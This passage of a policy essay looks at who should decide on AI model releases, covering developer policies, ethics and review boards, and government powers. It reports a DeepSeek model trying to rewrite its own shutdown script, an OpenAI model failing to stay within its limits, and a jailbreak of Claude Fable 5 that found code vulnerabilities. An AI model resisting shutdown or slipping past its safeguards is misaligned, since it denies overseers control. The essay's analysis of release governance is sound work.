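Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is mediocre at biology and persuasion but finds software weaknesses as well as the best closed models. That model would be L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could still offer it through its website after separately assessing that channel. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the remaining risk stays far enough below the red line for cyberattacks. If it can't, it may pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The Bulgarian report says that Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with weakened abilities for cyberattacks.

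DeepSeek will test such models without its online filters, and a result that appeared about a week before the policy shows how much that can matter. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A developer who tested only the online service would have seen the 12% rate and published a model that did this 40% of the time.

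DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted service but less useful for a downloadable model, because anyone with the weights can train the inclination into it, as the Middlebury researchers did when they trained GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

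Comparing a new model with existing ones is a practical way to estimate marginal risk. If a stronger model is already free to download, one more release adds little. But the reference point rises whenever anyone publishes something better. A model that DeepSeek rates L2 in March can become L1 in April because a competitor released a stronger one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. If DeepSeek already has the strongest open-weight model, it compares new models with its own. DeepSeek would also give an L1 rating to a slightly weaker model that is much cheaper to run, even if that let many more people use a dangerous ability. The red lines are the only fixed limit, and DeepSeek checks models against them only from L2 up.

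DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mostly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its analyses of the safety margin. DeepSeek does promise to state in the documentation for future models which risks it evaluated and why it published. Readers will therefore learn that the company found a margin, but perhaps not how wide it is or how it was measured.

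DeepSeek has not yet had to apply the policy to a hard case, since it has not identified any model that it will keep closed. 刘 doubts whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interest. That conflict is sharper for DeepSeek than for most companies, because it won its users through free downloads.

### A release stopped and a pledge withdrawn

Two decisions in 2026 show what developers do when that conflict arises. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits on what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

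This is close to the ideal case for leaving the decision to developers. OpenAI found the fault itself, before any customer could run into it, and gave up a launch without waiting for a regulator. Probably no one else could have acted as early. But people outside the company learned of the decision through a newspaper, and can't tell how bad the results were or what would have been good enough to launch. If another company had found the same fault and launched anyway, outsiders might never have heard about it.

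Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

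The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its competitors continue, because the careful company falls behind and the most capable models then come from less careful ones. OpenAI had similarly written in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument fails if every company adopts it. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so a promise to pause only when ahead binds none of them, just when they are most tempted to cut corners. Every company might prefer that they all stop, but each could carry on without breaking its own policy. A company can't solve this problem by writing a better framework, because it needs a commitment from its competitors.

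A company can also be more careful than its written commitments require. 刘 reports that Anthropic, for safety reasons, postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of training) from November 2026 to January 2027, and that OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. If the account of Anthropic is right, the company slowed down nine months after it had withdrawn its promise to do so. Dropping a pledge therefore does not prove that a company has stopped being careful, but it does remove a commitment that employees, customers and governments could hold the company to when the next delay is more expensive.

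### What would let an ethics board stop a release

One way to make such decisions less dependent on the mood of a company's leaders is to give part of the decision to an ethics board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), broke the design of one into five choices:

1. What the board is responsible for
2. What legal form it takes
3. Who sits on it
4. How it decides, and whether its decisions bind the company
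5. What resources it gets

They offered these as options for companies and did not recommend one model. For stopping a release, the fourth choice matters most, because a board whose decisions do not bind can only advise. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of this kind. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine members resigned in public, and the embarrassment led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had failed to do. But members can resign only once, and resigning works only if outsiders care.

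A board with binding power can do little without the right responsibilities. Schuett and colleagues discuss tasks such as advising the directors, supporting risk assessments, overseeing the release of models and papers, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. A board that only interprets the company's ethical principles may never learn that a launch is due. To stop a launch, the board has to see the test results beforehand, and the company must be unable to proceed until the board has answered. If silence counted as consent, managers could get a release through by sending the file too late for the board to review it.

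The board's legal form determines whether it survives its first unpopular decision. A company can dissolve an internal committee or replace its members whenever it likes. Google closed an external advisory council in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, because of a dispute over its members. Meta gave more independence to its Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts stay on Meta's platforms. Meta put the board's funding into a trust and agreed to follow its rulings. An arrangement like this is harder to undo, but outsiders know less about a system than the people who built it. The developer's knowledge was the best reason for letting it decide.

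Boards also fail in less visible ways because of their membership and resources. Part-time members who can't hire their own experts have to rely on the product team's summaries. If a board must be unanimous to stop a launch, any one member can let it through, so a simple majority is safer for this decision.

DeepSeek's ethics committee does well on some of these choices. It must approve the publication of weights for any model rated L2 or above, which gives it a binding veto on paper. The company also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that release them. But the committee is internal. 刘 describes at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, with outside experts joining when necessary. Several of those departments will want the release to go ahead, and their members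 on the committee presumably still answer to the managers who want it. The committee is much more likely to stop a release that the company's leaders are unsure about than one they are determined to make.

### When the output is a paper

Companies also decide which of their researchers' papers to publish, and the case for letting them decide is weaker here. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety but did not say how much weight each had.

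Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its rules for publishing research in 2025. In *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, the Financial Times cited seven current and former researchers who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its own Gemini models look bad, and they did not give misuse as the main reason.

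Google's handling of research that criticised its products had already caused a public dispute. In late November 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She lost her job in early December in the argument that followed. Google said the paper had not met its standards. The paper appeared at a conference the next year, and other researchers have cited it thousands of times.

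A company that shelves a finished model gives up revenue, so outsiders have some reason to believe that it saw a real danger. But a company that withholds a method loses little and keeps an advantage over its competitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for safety or commercial reasons. The same is true when a company that sells access through an API withholds its weights, though not when a company like DeepSeek does, because it has built its reputation on downloads.

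It would help here to adopt Crootof's proposal that whoever withholds something should say what it does and why they are withholding it. A company could go further and sort the papers it withholds or delays by reason, so that a six-month delay to protect a product is never counted as withholding for public safety. It could then publish the number of papers in each category without revealing their contents.

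## The case for an independent review board

An independent review board could judge whether a company is holding back a paper for safety or to protect a product. Its members, who would have no product of their own to sell, would read the paper in confidence and say publicly whether the company's stated reason holds up.

A standing board would also see many cases. Conference volunteers change from year to year, and when two NeurIPS committees read the same submissions in 2021, they mostly flagged different ones. Board members with a record of past decisions can compare a new model with one they considered last year, and they have to explain any difference in treatment. Researchers can consult the same record before they choose a project. The board might also notice when harmless-looking results from two laboratories are dangerous in combination.

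With an independent review board, authors would no longer have to make a judgement they were not trained to make. A speech researcher knows how closely a cloned voice matches the original, but probably not how telephone fraudsters choose their victims. Some researchers would welcome the help. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earth scientist who said that investigators are often "not qualified to make that decision" and that an expert body would protect both them and the public.

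### The 2022 proposal from Stanford

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models. They objected to each developer setting its own release policy because one careless developer could do serious harm, and developers working separately would duplicate the work of discovering the same dangers.

The proposed board would review only one kind of release, research access, which means letting outside researchers use a model, its code or its data. It would not consider product launches. Developers would not submit their models for approval, because the proposals would come from the researchers who wanted access.

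Suppose a company has trained a large language model and wants outsiders to study it. It posts a call describing the model and the research it considers most urgent. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has memorised private data replies with a two- or three-page proposal. She explains her goal, the access and computing power she needs, the harm her research could do, and how she will limit it. She also links to any similar proposals she has sent to other developers, so that the reviewers can coordinate.

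The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three members, one of them from the developer. The reviewers judge its scientific merit, its importance (they may favour work on safety and bias) and its ethics statement. They can question the researcher and negotiate a different kind of access. The developer might run the test for her, let her send requests through an API, let her work with the weights on its computers, or give her a copy of them. The chairs then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer makes the final decision.

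Each decision would concern one researcher using one model for one purpose at a particular time. Liang and colleagues thought people could weigh benefits and risks much more easily in a concrete case than in a general policy. Norms would develop case by case, much as common law does.

The developer could ignore the board's recommendation, but everyone would know that it had. The board was meant to develop norms, which it could not do unless developers chose to take part. Liang and colleagues thought that a board dominated by developers would not earn public trust, but that a board without them might achieve little and become unrealistic. To attract developers, they relied on the benefits of joining, such as outside advice, help from researchers, and no longer having to set the standards alone. They also expected the discussions to change some developers' minds before any public disagreement.

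A voluntary scheme suits companies that want to look responsible. But the proposal was partly meant to address the danger of a single developer releasing something unsafe, and that developer is the least likely to post a call. A company could also follow every recommendation on research access and still launch a dangerous product.

Nobody appears to have set up the board. Nine months after the proposal, Solaiman wrote that discussions about safe release still had no standards body or default convener, though she credited the Stanford call with making space for them. The big developers could already choose their own outside researchers, so they probably saw little reason to share that choice with a board.

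### Grant money that waits for a review

Another Stanford scheme had more force because researchers could not receive grant money until they had completed its review. Under federal rules, institutional review boards at US universities are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains. In 2020 Stanford therefore set up a separate panel to review projects seeking grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

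Applicants add a statement, usually about a page long, to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed and ran the review, added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

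The funder judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each one, one from broadly the same field and one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals that raise the most concern. Applicants see the anonymous comments but not the ratings. Proposals that raise little concern go straight through. For the others, the chairs relay questions and answers between the panel and the applicants until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding. The funder makes the final decision.

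In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the researchers to respond on all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Researchers mentioned possible misuse in 10 of their statements, and the panel raised it for 8 more.

Some teams made specific commitments. After the panel asked what would stop schools from replacing teachers with AI tutors, the group building the tutors said it would design them assuming a teacher is in the room. A team working on a workplace stress sensor promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. The panel was less demanding about a project on satellite-type sensing, whose team argued that repressive governments already had the resources to collect the data that surveillance models need. The panel replied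 that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it, but passed the project without requiring an answer.

Twenty-six researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, 8 of them only if it was compulsory. Fifteen (58%) said it had influenced the design of their project, including four of the six whom the panel had asked for a response. With so few respondents, that share is uncertain, and the peer-reviewed version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. In interviews with 16 researchers, 4 could name a concrete change. One engineering team was thinking of rebuilding its research question around privacy. Another interviewee had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so the advice came too late.

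The favourable ratings came from people who wanted the grants, a few of whom had applied because of the ethics review. Nobody measured how they thought about such risks beforehand. The survey shows that a compulsory review can be quick and useful enough for researchers to tolerate, but not that it made any project safer. The record of 41 approvals could mean that coaching fixed every serious problem or that the panel was lenient. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

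The review continued after the trial, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%.

One of those projects shows how a board builds precedents. Researchers wanted to train a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel thought these measures too weak for a tool so attractive to criminals. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The panel then began writing a general framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine,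 which later applicants could use.

### Vetted access to withheld protein data

A board can also decide who may see material that its authors have withheld. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, has run a scheme like this since 2025 for research that began at Microsoft.

The researchers tested software that companies use to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Working entirely on computers, they used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of hazardous proteins such as ricin, and the software failed to recognise some of them. They worked with four DNA companies to improve the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the paper that Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. They delayed publication until the improvements were in wide use, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

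The researchers still had to decide what to do with the data and code, which other scientists need to check the result but which also show how to get round older software. Of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted, some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, and some urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. Anyone who wants the material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the files into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved users sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to disclose it.

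IBBIS can declassify files when the risk subsides, and a trusted successor would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the costs. The editors of *Science* accepted the scheme, and Microsoft believes they were the first at a leading journal to endorse tiered access for an information hazard. Without a journal's acceptance, authors might have to choose between withholding data and publishing in a good journal.

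All this is much more careful than searching Google for a stranger's name, as some AI researchers did in 2019. An approved scientist could still pass on a file. Solaiman made a similar point about downloadable models: whoever grants access can't fully monitor screen-sharing, borrowed logins or copied files, though vetting is still a barrier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares the responsibility more widely for the genome of HeLa cells, a line that laboratories around the world have grown from one patient's tumour. Its *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* requires the researcher's institution to accept the terms too, which gives it a reason to supervise.

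The IBBIS committee has an easier job than a full review board would, because the study's authors had already agreed to withhold the files and the committee only decides who may have them. A board for AI research would sometimes have to tell authors to withhold something they wanted to publish, as a US biosecurity board once did with papers on bird flu. Access schemes are spreading nonetheless. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers of access for the tools themselves.

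### What a board must settle

Anyone who sets up a review board for several universities or companies has to answer six questions:

1. Trigger: which work must go to the board, and at what stage?
2. Membership: who sits on it, who chooses them, and when must a member stand aside?
3. Deadline: how long does the board have, and what happens if it is late?
4. Binding force: does it advise or rule?
5. Appeal: who can ask it to reconsider, and on what grounds?
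6. Published reasons: what does the public learn about each decision?

In a hypothetical case, a university speech laboratory has built a model that can copy a voice from five seconds of recording and speak in that voice live during a telephone call, all on an ordinary laptop. No model already available for download can do both. The model would be valuable to people who are losing their voices to illness, and the laboratory wants to publish the paper, the code and the weights. The university shares a review board with a dozen other universities and the funder that paid for the work.

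### The voice cloner goes to the board

If laboratories could choose whether to apply, the board would mostly see careful teams. Review therefore has to be compulsory, under a rule clear enough that nobody can argue about whether it applies. A rule covering "research that might be dangerous" would be too vague. A better one would cover any model that can imitate a particular person, and would require review when the team applies for money and again before it gives the weights to anyone outside. At the first review, the board could ask the team to build a detector and get consent for its recordings while there is still time. At the second, it would deal with what nobody could know at the start, such as that the model needs only five seconds of speech. Stanford's reviewers reached a similar conclusion and planned to ask grant holders for annual updates.

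Seven people hear the case. Two are speech researchers from other universities. The others are a bank's fraud investigator, a telephone company's security engineer, a lawyer, a philosopher, and someone who works with patients who have lost their voices. Stanford's panel drew on nine academic departments but included nobody from the communities the research would affect, which Bernstein and colleagues called an obvious limitation. The fraud investigator is probably the only member who knows whether five seconds is enough to fool a customer's relatives, or whether the gangs already do so without it.

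Critics warn of capture, in which the people under review come to control the reviewers, and recent arrangements at AI companies give them good reason. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which employees they talk to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the report relied partly on the assessors' own announcements. One assessor, Apollo Research, accepted that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

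The voice-cloning board can avoid most of this with rules that it adopts before any case arrives. The universities appoint members for fixed terms, and no laboratory can reject a member for its own case. The board, not the laboratory, decides which files and people it needs. The laboratory answers questions but has no vote, unlike the developer in the 2022 proposal. Members declare who funds them as well as who employs them, because employment ties are easy to spot but funding ties can be just as awkward. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation found close ties between its AI panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

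Capture among academics is usually milder and harder to see. The two speech researchers may need the laboratory's head to support their own grant applications next year. Stanford hid the names of first-round reviewers to protect relations between colleagues. The shared board could do the same, but in a small field people often guess who the reviewers are. Drawing members from a dozen universities helps more, because the board can usually find a specialist who doesn't depend on the laboratory.

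Delay is the complaint that researchers are likely to feel first. Existing reviews vary enormously in speed:

| What people request | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Ethics and society review of a Stanford grant | One to two weeks of panel feedback |
| Data on brain injuries from the US database FITBIR | About 10 working days |
| Biological samples from IDATA, a US National Cancer Institute study | 4 to 6 months |

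The times come from Stanford's page, FITBIR's *Access Data* and the cancer institute's application system, CDAS. Six months would be a serious delay in speech research, since another group might publish a similar model before the board had ruled. A limit of 20 working days looks feasible for the voice cloner, especially as the board knows the project from its first review. To meet that limit, the board would have to spend little time on harmless work. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that if staff or junior researchers sorted the proposals first, senior reviewers would need to read only about half of them.

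The board also needs a rule for when it misses its own deadline. If late cases are approved automatically, a busy board will release dangerous models by accident, but if they are rejected automatically, it can block research without giving a reason. The rule could depend on whether the release can be undone. After 20 days without a ruling, the laboratory could publish the paper and offer the model through a website that it can switch off, but it would still have to wait for a decision on the weights. The chair would then have to explain the delay to the universities.

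In this case the board rules in time and lets the laboratory publish the full paper, because rebuilding the model from a description would take a specialist team and because telephone companies need to know what is coming. Patients can use the model through clinics, which confirm that each person is copying their own voice. Other researchers may study the weights on the university's computers, a form of access that Liang and colleagues suggested, so that no copies leave the building. Nobody may publish the weights for nine months. If another group publishes a comparable model before then, the board will reopen the case at once, since withholding this one would then prevent little.

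The laboratory's obligations depend on what it signed. Here the grant agreement makes the ruling on the weights binding, while comments on the paper are only advice. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar division of powers. Its rulings on posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations (Oversight Board, 2026). By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by its own count (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). A response can be a refusal, so the number doesn't show how much influence the board has. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers, extends the argument for independent oversight to their industry.

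Researchers may accept a board with the power to reject proposals. In the Stanford survey, 20 of 26 respondents agreed at least somewhat that the panel should have this power, and only one disagreed. Several engineers were more doubtful in interviews. One thought a board should stop research only if it could show immediate harm to people, not because of what a technology might become. A medical researcher was unsure how much power the panel should have because, unlike an institutional review board, it would suffer no consequences for approving harmful research. The voice-cloning board could partly meet this objection by publishing a review whenever a model it had cleared or held back later caused a public dispute.

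The laboratory appeals, arguing that the board misunderstood its results. It says the model needs five seconds of clean studio sound and performs badly on voicemail greetings, the recordings a fraudster would have. Three members who weren't at the first hearing test the claim with ordinary recordings. Errors like this are likely whenever people from several fields judge specialist work. At Stanford, panel members asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The team explained that being near an ice sheet doesn't make a community's sea level more likely to change, and the panel dropped the question.

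If only laboratories can appeal, the board will hear many arguments that it was too strict and none that it was too lax, which could make it more permissive over the years. To counter this, the board could also let a bank or a charity for fraud victims ask it to reconsider an approved release, if they have new evidence and the weights are still private.

The board then publishes its reasons, including the vote, any dissent and what would change its mind. It leaves out the recordings that fooled the bank's staff most easily. Tech Policy Press's *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that published decisions create precedents, allow criticism and help show that an institution has avoided capture. If another laboratory brings the board a model that needs eight seconds a year later, they can both start from this ruling.

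Companies most resist giving up control over what outside evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators may publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder for the same people to compare two companies' models, and such comparisons are a large part of what a shared board offers.

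*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a better rule from Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from the two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. The voice-cloning board could apply the same rule to the laboratory's commercial partners and make the final decision on each cut itself.

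### Where a board gets its authority

The voice-cloning laboratory obeys because it wants the grant. Stanford's panel worked the same way, and *Science* could have refused a paper whose authors withheld data without an acceptable scheme. IBBIS has authority because it holds the files. In each case, the reviewers depend on someone who controls something researchers need.

The obvious way to extend this is to persuade larger funders to join. In 2024 Stanford HAI urged the US National Science Foundation, which already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, to also ask how it could cause harm. It suggested adding one or two suitable reviewers to the existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate process. This would reach far more projects than one university can. But the reviewers would work for the foundation and disband after each round, so the foundation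 would have to keep its own record of cases.

Even if a large funder requires review, some research will escape it. Bernstein and colleagues argued that the Stanford review did not threaten academic freedom, because researchers could still pursue the work with money from elsewhere. That is a good argument about freedom, but it also means that a determined team can avoid the board. If every funder adopted the same review, teams could no longer do so, but they would also lose the alternative that made the review easy to accept. The board would then need a much higher standard of proof before it refused anything, along with a proper appeals process.

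Suppose instead that a start-up built the voice cloner with its investors' money. It has no grant to lose, doesn't need a journal and keeps the weights on its own machines. The board could invite it to apply, and the start-up might accept if banks or telephone companies refused to deal with unreviewed voice products. Otherwise it could publish the weights immediately unless a law required it to wait.

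## The case for letting governments decide

A government can by law require every developer to submit its models for review, fine the ones that refuse, and go to court to stop a release. Conferences, companies and review boards can't do this to developers that don't want to cooperate. A start-up that builds a voice cloner with its investors' money, for example, can ignore a review board.

A law also binds competitors at the same time. Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge by arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind those that carry on. If every developer in a market has to meet the same conditions before launch, a careful company no longer falls behind by meeting them.

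Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a criminal gang or hostile state is trying to break into power stations and lacks only a particular skill. That would matter a great deal in judging a model with that skill, but the agency couldn't write it in a conference review. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography before deciding what to disclose.

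A dangerous release would mostly hurt people who are not the developer's customers, colleagues or funders. They can't take their business elsewhere or resign from its ethics board, but they can help vote out a government. Elected representatives can also question officials, and judges can overturn officials' decisions. The public can't replace the members of an independent board, though such a board may be wiser than a government.

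Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, wants governments to use this power before release. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him telling the Guardian that AI needs something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Developers would have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm. He compared the alternative, in which companies release first and victims sue later, with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects.

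Hinton had already called for FDA-style approval a month earlier, Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He also joined 400 scientists in asking for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, dates the Guardian interview to 3 November 2026 and describes the proposed authority as international. Tom's Guide took him to mean a US federal agency, though the words it quotes would fit either.

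The history of thalidomide supports a government veto, but it also shows why a national one might not be enough for AI. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence and never approved the drug, so the United States largely escaped the birth defects it caused in Europe. The national veto worked because pills have to cross a border, whereas anyone can download model weights from another country. A government that blocks a release at home may therefore still face the same model from abroad. An international authority might prevent this, but none exists, and governments would have to agree to obey it.

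### Four powers that governments can use

A government can advise developers, test models they volunteer, require its approval before a release, or issue orders and fines afterward. Developers still make the final decision under the first two options.

| Power | What the government does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publishes guidance or seeks promises that it can't enforce | NTIA's 2024 report on open weights; the White House accord of September 2026 |
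| Voluntary testing | Examines a model if the developer agrees | The US executive order of June 2026, the framework that followed it, and the preview of GPT-5.6 |
| Veto before release | Forbids release until it has approved | Hinton's proposal; in part, China's registration of public chatbots |
| Orders and penalties after release | Restricts or withdraws a model, or fines its developer | The US order on Claude Fable 5; the EU's AI Act |

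Of existing rules, China's come closest to a government veto. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Much of that assessment concerns political content, and the rules cover services, so they aren't a general test of whether model weights are safe to publish.

In 2024, when open weights were the main dispute, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting them, and also too little evidence to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one.

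The agency wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, so that officials would know how long they had to act. For example, if a closed model can find serious software flaws in January and open models usually catch up in nine months, officials have until about October. Restrictions do little once a single open model has the ability.

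NTIA warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of these risks. It also warned against relying on size to identify dangerous models, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed its 70-billion-parameter predecessor on several tests. It named export-control law as one possible way to restrict access but did not examine whether this would be legal. Its parent department, Commerce, tried to restrict access this way two years later.

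### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

In the year's first US step, President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI said the same week that it would take part (Dent, 2026). The order gave the government no veto, so a developer could launch a model after the 30 days even if officials objected.

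Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month as the public version of a more powerful model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

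The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It saw no other way to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed Lutnick's decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said a letter like Lutnick's did not need their approval.

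Lutnick's department did not explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that the method came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the job of assessing models belongs to another part of Commerce, the Center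 for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. By its account, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that in thousands of hours of attempts, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It added that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because every developer's safeguards have such holes.

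Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But Kessler described the government's evaluation only in general terms, so the public has a detailed account only from Anthropic. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the testing produced no ruling that Anthropic could rely on, and officials objected when customers were already using the model. A proper veto would have required them to object earlier.

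The legal basis was also doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. Under export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export only if there is a "release", which normally means handing over something like source code. Fable 5's users get answers to their prompts but never see the weights.

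Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, and so gain much of the technology. The regulations give that argument little support, because they exclude compiled software from the same rule even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

Giving a foreigner the weights themselves would probably count as a release. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and a developer that has posted its weights online could try to claim that exemption. Even if the claim failed, Commerce could not recover the copies by sending a letter, so the power it used on a hosted model would be much weaker against open weights.

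On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. Three days later, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to actively deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to a letter described by Ghaffary and Eastland. At the start of June, Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly. Commerce got these promises in less than three weeks, much faster than a court usually decides whether an order is lawful.

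### From GPT-5.6 to the White House accord

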